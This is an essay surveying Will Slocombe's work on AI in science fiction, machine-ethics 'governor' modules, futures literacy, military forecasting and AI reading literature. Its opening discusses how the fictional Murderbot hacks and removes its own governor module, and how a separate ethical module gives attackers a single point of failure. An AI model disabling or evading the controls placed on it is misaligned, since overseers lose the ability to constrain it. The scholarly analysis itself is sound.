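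The module thus failed at the one thing everybody wanted from it, and it had no rule against its own removal. Murderbot worked out the codes from a download of company specifications. For Slocombe and Dennis, this suggests that the module runs alongside Murderbot's mind. If the module were the foundation of all Murderbot's thinking, Murderbot would have to rewrite that thinking from the inside. They also see a circularity in the story, since Murderbot needs some freedom of action to find and remove the module that denies it that freedom.

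In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), Murderbot drops down a mine shaft to save a worker named Sekai, although the control system has ordered it to wait for a safety robot that would arrive too late. With a working governor module, it would have obeyed, and she would have died. Another company in the series uses constructs to commit murder for profit. Slocombe and Dennis conclude, again in a footnote, that a governor module contains only the rules that one party imposes on another, not a universal ethics. This point belonged in the main text because it changes how readers understand the module's purpose. The module in Tlacey's ComfortUnit, for example, protects Tlacey but not the ComfortUnit itself.

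### Moral judges in real machines

The second half of the chapter compares Wells's invention with research in machine ethics, the branch of computer science that tries to build moral reasoning into computer systems. Researchers have designed several real governors, mostly placing them beside the decision-making system because deep neural networks are hard to analyse. The network can then generate possible actions, which a small module screens using plain rules that are easy to check.

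The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed one of the earliest governors, for an autonomous weapon. The targeting system proposes a target, and the governor vetoes it if the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid attacking it, as they might with a religious site. Otherwise, the governor chooses the weapon, the pattern of attack and the point of release to limit collateral damage, and checks that the expected damage is proportionate. The governor can therefore stop the weapon from bombing a temple, even though, in the chapter's terms, the weapon can still conceive of doing so.

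Alan Winfield and colleagues worked on a robot that shares a space with a person who may be walking towards a hazard. The robot simulates the results of each possible action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it carries on with its task. Otherwise, it takes the action that is safest for the person. This is close to Asimov's First Law, including its clause on inaction, but Winfield's team noted that the robot is not necessarily ethical in any formal sense.

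To follow even this simple rule, a robot has to recognise a human, know what can injure one and predict what will happen next. Harm can also mean distress or a loss of dignity, so some researchers, including Dennis, have proposed several governors that assess an action against different values. Someone then has to decide how to weigh, for example, privacy against safety.

Some governors can also do more than veto actions. They can insist on an action that their rules make obligatory, even if the rest of the system never suggested it. In a design that Dennis published with Paul Bremner, Winfield and Michael Fisher in 2019, the governor can reject every option as too dangerous for the person and make the system search for more. Slocombe and Dennis say that such a module is less like a judge and more like a higher level of thought. They suggest that more complicated machines may need more complicated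 governors. This is plausible, but designers separate the governor from the rest of the system so that people can check it, and each new power makes that harder.

Simplicity also has a drawback. Slocombe and Dennis cite a 2018 paper by Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield, "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots", which warns that a separate ethical module gives the whole system a single point of failure. An attacker who wants to corrupt the machine knows exactly what to target. Murderbot hacked itself in this way, so Wells's fiction closely matches the engineering literature on this point.

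The chapter ends with doubts about whether Murderbot is an AI. It has a human face and cloned tissue, and one could read it as an enslaved cyborg trained to think of itself as a machine. On that reading, the governor module has little to do with ethics. Slocombe and Dennis suggest that governor modules might ensure ethical behaviour in real life but serve to control and manipulate in science fiction. Their own footnote about imposed rules makes this contrast hard to maintain, since Arkin's governor enforces rules of engagement, which one side in a war writes for itself.

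## Forecasting, futures work and machines as readers

While writing about fictional machines, Slocombe also took science fiction to organisations that have to plan ahead. Jones mentions projects on defence and security, the environment, education and the car industry. In this work Slocombe uses stories to change how people think, not just to find out what they believe, which is a bolder aim and needs different evidence.

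### Futures literacy and FLiNT

Futures literacy is the skill of imagining several possible futures and using them to think about decisions in the present. The University of St Andrews' *Useful Fiction and Autoethnography* (2022), by the makers of a podcast that had Slocombe as a guest, describes it as something anyone can develop. With Genevieve Liveley, a classicist at Bristol, and Emily Spiers, a Germanist at Lancaster, Slocombe founded FLiNT (Futures Literacy through Narrative), a consortium that helps organisations think about the future. Its partners have included the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the British Ministry of Defence.

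The three founders, Liveley, Slocombe and Spiers, set out their approach in *Futures Literacy through Narrative*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2021. They start by observing that any scenario about the future is a story about a world that does not exist, so what scholars know about reading fiction should apply to planning. Their main example is the "principle of minimal departure", which the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan described in 1980. Readers assume that a fictional world is like their own until the text indicates otherwise. Even in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", they imagine the "slithy toves" as something like animals they know. Planners likewise tend to assume that the future will match the present except where someone has pointed out a difference.

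Ryan later added that people may also do the reverse, using fiction to fill gaps in their knowledge of the real world. A planner who has seen many thrillers is likely to imagine a future with similar devices and villains, and so to overestimate how dramatic and dangerous it will be.

Part of FLiNT's remedy is a series of workshops in which each participant invents a character, and the group then devises a future world that could bring the characters together by a given date. A facilitator asks the characters about their values and beliefs, and participants start to switch between "she" and "I". Liveley and her co-authors hope that people who speak as someone else will notice possibilities they would otherwise miss. They quote one participant who learned that "the present is not a fixed point". This is encouraging, but it does not show that she planned better afterwards, and they do not compare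 the participants with a group that used ordinary methods.

The other part of the remedy is science fiction. They distinguish extrapolation, which extends a trend and assumes the conditions behind it will last, from speculation, which changes those conditions. They do not judge science fiction by its predictions, preferring the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam", meaning an invention's social effects.

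The article first warns that fiction distorts people's ideas of the future, then recommends fiction as a corrective. These positions are consistent only if the benefit comes from reading critically, which is roughly what the article concludes. If so, trained critics should produce scenarios that resemble films less than other planners' scenarios do. The article does not test this prediction, though a researcher could.

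FLiNT also led a project on climate change in Wales. Elias and Liveley (2023), in *Ensuring everyone has a voice in imaging the Future*, describe how schoolchildren and young adults wrote postcards to and from the future, while groups missing from the public discussion took part in storytelling workshops. This is an easier use for stories, because they can help people tell officials about their hopes and fears whether or not the imagined futures come true.

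### The Museum of the Future

Dstl built a virtual-reality "Museum of the Future" to make people aware of coming defence and security technologies. Spiers, Slocombe and colleagues designed three experimental environments inside it to emphasise how uncertain the future is, which they discuss in *Estrangement, immersion, and the future* (2022). They mainly used cognitive estrangement, the critic Darko Suvin's term for the way science fiction makes the familiar world look strange. They wanted visitors to question their assumptions and rely less on "knowledge shields", the arguments people use to explain away evidence that does not fit their beliefs.

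The study's conclusions are about design. Spiers and her colleagues explain how they put the team together, what principles they followed and how narrative techniques helped them build worlds that can offer new ways of considering the future. Their abstract includes no measurement of visitors' thinking before and after a visit, which would be needed to show that the museum makes anyone's thinking more flexible or that the effect lasts.

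### What militaries take from science fiction

Slocombe was working with members of the armed forces when he published *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas* in *The Conversation* in July 2021. He complains that military planners take gadgets from the genre and ignore its social commentary (Slocombe, 2021). His main example is a report on human augmentation by British and German defence planners, in which he found a reference to "science fiction inspired suits" and a remark about technologies that used to be science fiction, but almost nothing else from the genre. Yet novelists and game designers have imagined enhanced bodies for decades, and in their stories augmentation often leads to new inequalities and conflicts.

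The planners described the human being as a platform to optimise, and wrote of "supercivilians" as well as supersoldiers. Slocombe asks how workplaces would cope with employees who bring their own enhancements, and what black markets would emerge to sell cheap ones. He does not think science fiction has all the answers, but he argues that military reports "aren't nearly science fictional enough".

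The writer Andrew Liptak, whose articles Slocombe had cited, was annoyed and replied in *The role of the military's science fiction* that "the opposite is true". He pointed to novels written to draw attention to worrying trends, such as *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In*, by August Cole and P. W. Singer, and *2034*, by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis.

One report is weak evidence for a charge against militaries in general, and Slocombe lists American, French, Australian and German schemes that use novels or novelists. But *Ghost Fleet* and *2034* are about future wars with China, and a warning about an enemy's weapons is not the social criticism that Slocombe finds lacking, which would also apply to a military's own plans. *Burn-In*, which is about automation in the United States, is a better counterexample.

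Using more fiction would not necessarily help. In their editorial for the 2023 *Futures* issue of Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's journal, Jo Lindsay Walton and Polina Levontin note that militaries have hired writers to make experts' scenarios feel more poignant. Such writers illustrate conclusions that planners have already reached, and may strengthen their biases. Slocombe's work for Dstl was also for a defence client, but it had the opposite purpose.

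### Superforecasting and its fictional ancestors

In the same issue of *Vector*, Slocombe published "Science Fiction and the Predictable Perils of Superforecasting". Superforecasting is Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's name for unusually accurate probability forecasting. Their 2015 book describes a competition run by the research arm of the American intelligence community, in which the best volunteers did better than specialists, including some with access to non-public information. These volunteers tended to question their own assumptions, break problems into smaller ones and think in probabilities. Tetlock and Gardner insist on questions with a deadline, usually no more than months away, and an answer that anyone can check.

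Slocombe thinks that many people credit superforecasters with powers the book never claims for them, partly because they learned what a forecaster is from science fiction. One of the two characters he focuses on is Hari Seldon, who in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* (1951) invents psychohistory, a branch of mathematics that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. Seldon foresees the fall of the Galactic Empire and creates the Foundation to shorten the dark age that will follow. His method works only if the population does not know about the predictions, and it fails to predict the Mule, a mutant who can manipulate emotions.

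Fal 'Ngeestra, in Iain M. Banks's *Consider Phlebas* (1987), relies on intuition. She is one of thirty or forty people, out of eighteen trillion, who can judge what will happen about as well as the vastly intelligent machines called Minds. Banks suggests that this might be luck, since a few coins out of eighteen trillion would keep landing the same way up for a long time. If eighteen trillion people each tossed a coin 39 times, about 33 of them would get heads every time by chance. Tetlock and Gardner would test for luck by making the winners repeat the exercise, because people who were only lucky would eventually fail.

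From these stories Slocombe draws six conditions for forecasting:

1. **A coherent pattern.** Events have a structure that someone can detect.
2. **Extrapolation.** With enough information about the present, a forecaster can project the pattern forward.
3. **Tweaking.** People can change the outcome by acting on the key elements in the forecast.
4. **Separation.** The forecaster stands apart from the events.
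5. **External factors.** Something from outside the system, or something new inside it, can upset the forecast.
6. **Path blindness.** Once people act on a forecast, they cannot find out whether it would have come true.

He calls these necessary conditions, but some are hazards. A weather forecaster needs the first two but not the third, because predicting rain doesn't require being able to stop it. The fourth matters most to his argument. He thinks people treat forecasts as outside commentary, although a forecast that anyone acts on becomes part of the events it describes. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Flashforward* (1999), everyone on Earth glimpses two minutes of 2030. In the visions, the yen has lost half its value, so people sell it immediately. They also swamp the US Patent Office with inventions they saw.

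### The drone strike

Slocombe gives a military example. A government asks its superforecasters whether a hostile power will launch a successful drone strike on a particular base within six months, and they put the probability at 80%. The government can then strengthen the base's defences, move its valuable equipment, sabotage the drones or attack first. Each choice changes what the enemy is likely to do. The enemy might follow the equipment to its new site, or send ground troops to destroy the new defences.

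The enemy may have superforecasters too. They might also start at 80%, then drop to 40% when they realise that the other side expects an attack. Or the enemy could stage its preparations to produce the 80% forecast, then learn what the government values by watching how it moves its equipment. Slocombe notes that none of this makes the original forecast wrong, since it gave only an 80% chance.

The problem is worse than he suggests. Suppose the government strengthens the base whenever the forecast is above 50%, and that this cuts the risk from 80% to 40%. A forecast of 80% would then be wrong, because the government would respond by strengthening the base and the risk would fall to 40%. If the forecast were 40% instead, the government would leave the base as it was, so the risk would be 80% and the forecast would again be wrong.

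Forecasters can answer much of Slocombe's objection by making the forecast conditional on the decision. For example, they can say that the risk is 80% if the government does nothing and 40% if it strengthens the base. Both statements can be true, and together they are more useful to the person who has to choose. But the government can take only one option, so nobody can check the forecast for the other, which is his sixth condition again. Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because if governments strengthen bases mainly when an attack is coming, strikes may be more common at strengthened bases even though the defences work. An enemy who knows the forecasters' methods can also still feed them false signs.

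### What the Brier score measures

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the probability they gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average of these squares is the score. As Slocombe explains, 0 is the best possible score, 1 is the worst, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Tetlock and Gardner use an older version that doubles these figures.)

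A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Their average score on those events is:

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0 only when the evidence justifies certainty. Slocombe jokes that Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth who was always right and never believed, would have scored 0.

The drone strike example shows a weakness in the score. If the 80% warning leads the government to protect the base and no strike happens, the forecaster scores 0.64, much worse than someone who said 50%. Asking how likely a strike is if the government does nothing avoids this penalty, because that forecast is void once the government acts.

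Slocombe's main objection is that the score describes past forecasts, while a decision-maker needs to know whether the next one will be right. This is true of any track record, including a surgeon's. He also asks how likely an 80% forecast is to be accurate, as if it needed a second probability. A calibrated forecaster has already allowed for doubt in saying 80%, though their calibration may not carry over to a new kind of problem.

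Slocombe is more convincing on this point, where he cites the "Outside Context Problem" from Iain M. Banks's novel *Excession* (1996). In Banks's example, a prosperous island tribe has everything under control until an iron steamship arrives and its crew announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor. Even a good record of forecasting familiar events, such as harvests, would not have helped the islanders prepare for this.

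Slocombe says early on that he is not trying to invalidate superforecasting, and he ends by recommending the book's appendix of "Ten Commandments" for aspiring superforecasters. He values superforecasting for the habits that help people understand a problem and ask better questions, and he says it is "not about prediction at all". This goes too far, because the reason to copy these habits rather than another group's is that the people who had them predicted well.

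### Machines as readers

Slocombe has also written about machines and reading, in "Artificial Reading (Mk II)" (2016). It appeared in a special issue of the Greek journal *Gramma* on digital literary production and the humanities, which Rapatzikou and Leonard introduced (*Introduction*, 2016). At the time, software could count and compare the words in a novel but could not hold a sensible conversation about it.

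Slocombe and Liveley edited *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature* (2024), whose thirty chapters cover topics ranging from the history of computer-generated literature to copyright, artificial boyfriends and machine humour. In *The AI question, or what if Homer had ChatGPT?*, Richard Cole tests four text generators. He concludes that they "facilitate a performance" within a tradition, drawing on existing voices and formulae, more than they author works. In *Computational literary studies and AI*, Bode and Bradley observe that scholars who study literature with computers tend to treat their tools as representing literary works and cultures, and ask what the field could learn from newer thinking.

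Independent reviews of the handbook are hard to find. The Jean Golding Institute's *Book Launch* quotes Liveley, who edited the book, on its "30 new and exciting ideas". King's College London's *New handbook explores the future of literature in the AI era* praises its case for interdisciplinary work, but Kate Devlin of King's wrote the book's postscript.

In his own chapter, *AIs reading AI narratives?*, Slocombe (2024) asks how anyone, human or machine, could decide which texts belong in a collection of "AI narratives". He finds difficulties of definition, focus, presentation, content and referentiality (what a text refers to). Murderbot, whose status as an AI he and Dennis had already questioned, is an example of these difficulties. He concludes that there is a "fundamental misalignment" between the approaches of the humanities and those of large language models.

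According to *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), humanities scholars build their theories from specific objects, such as a poem or a court transcript. Developers of language models instead fit one system to an enormous mass of text. But the way developers build a model does not settle what it can do with a single poem. And if human scholars also struggle to define AI narratives, as Slocombe accepts, the struggle cannot show that machines are unsuited to the task.

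The claim is weaker still for the models of late 2026. They can process a whole novel, weigh the evidence for and against calling Murderbot an AI, and apply one definition to far more books than a critic could read. The choice of definition remains open, because a historian of computing and a scholar of slave narratives would want different collections, and neither would be the correct one. A model can compile both and make a case for either, so the difficulty lies more in the question than in the machines. Cole's conclusion is also out of date. Although current models still work within a tradition, as novelists do, they can plan, draft and revise a long story with little human help.

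Developers have trained language models on many novels, so a model that reads stories about AI is reading the kind of material that helped shape it. The model therefore lacks the separation that Slocombe's fourth condition requires of a forecaster. Human critics lack it too, and the FLiNT article accepts that nobody can step outside their own context.

### *Emergent Patterns* and recent activity

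Slocombe's book on AI in science fiction had not appeared by August 2026. He used the title "Emergent Patterns" for his Cambridge talk in 2017, and Jones called the book forthcoming in 2021. In 2023 his author's note in *Vector* gave the full title as *Emergent Patterns: Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Imagination* and described it as work in progress. The University of Liverpool's August 2026 list of his publications does not include the book or anything else dated after 2024. Since 2021, the public has gained a good deal of direct experience of AI through language models, which it can compare with the fiction.

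Slocombe joined the Association of Professional Futurists in 2022 and sat on an external Futures Advisory Group until August 2024. For 2025 and 2026, his University of Liverpool profile lists six doctoral examinations but no talks. The theses included one on surveillance fiction after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and one on the computational analysis of narrative structures.
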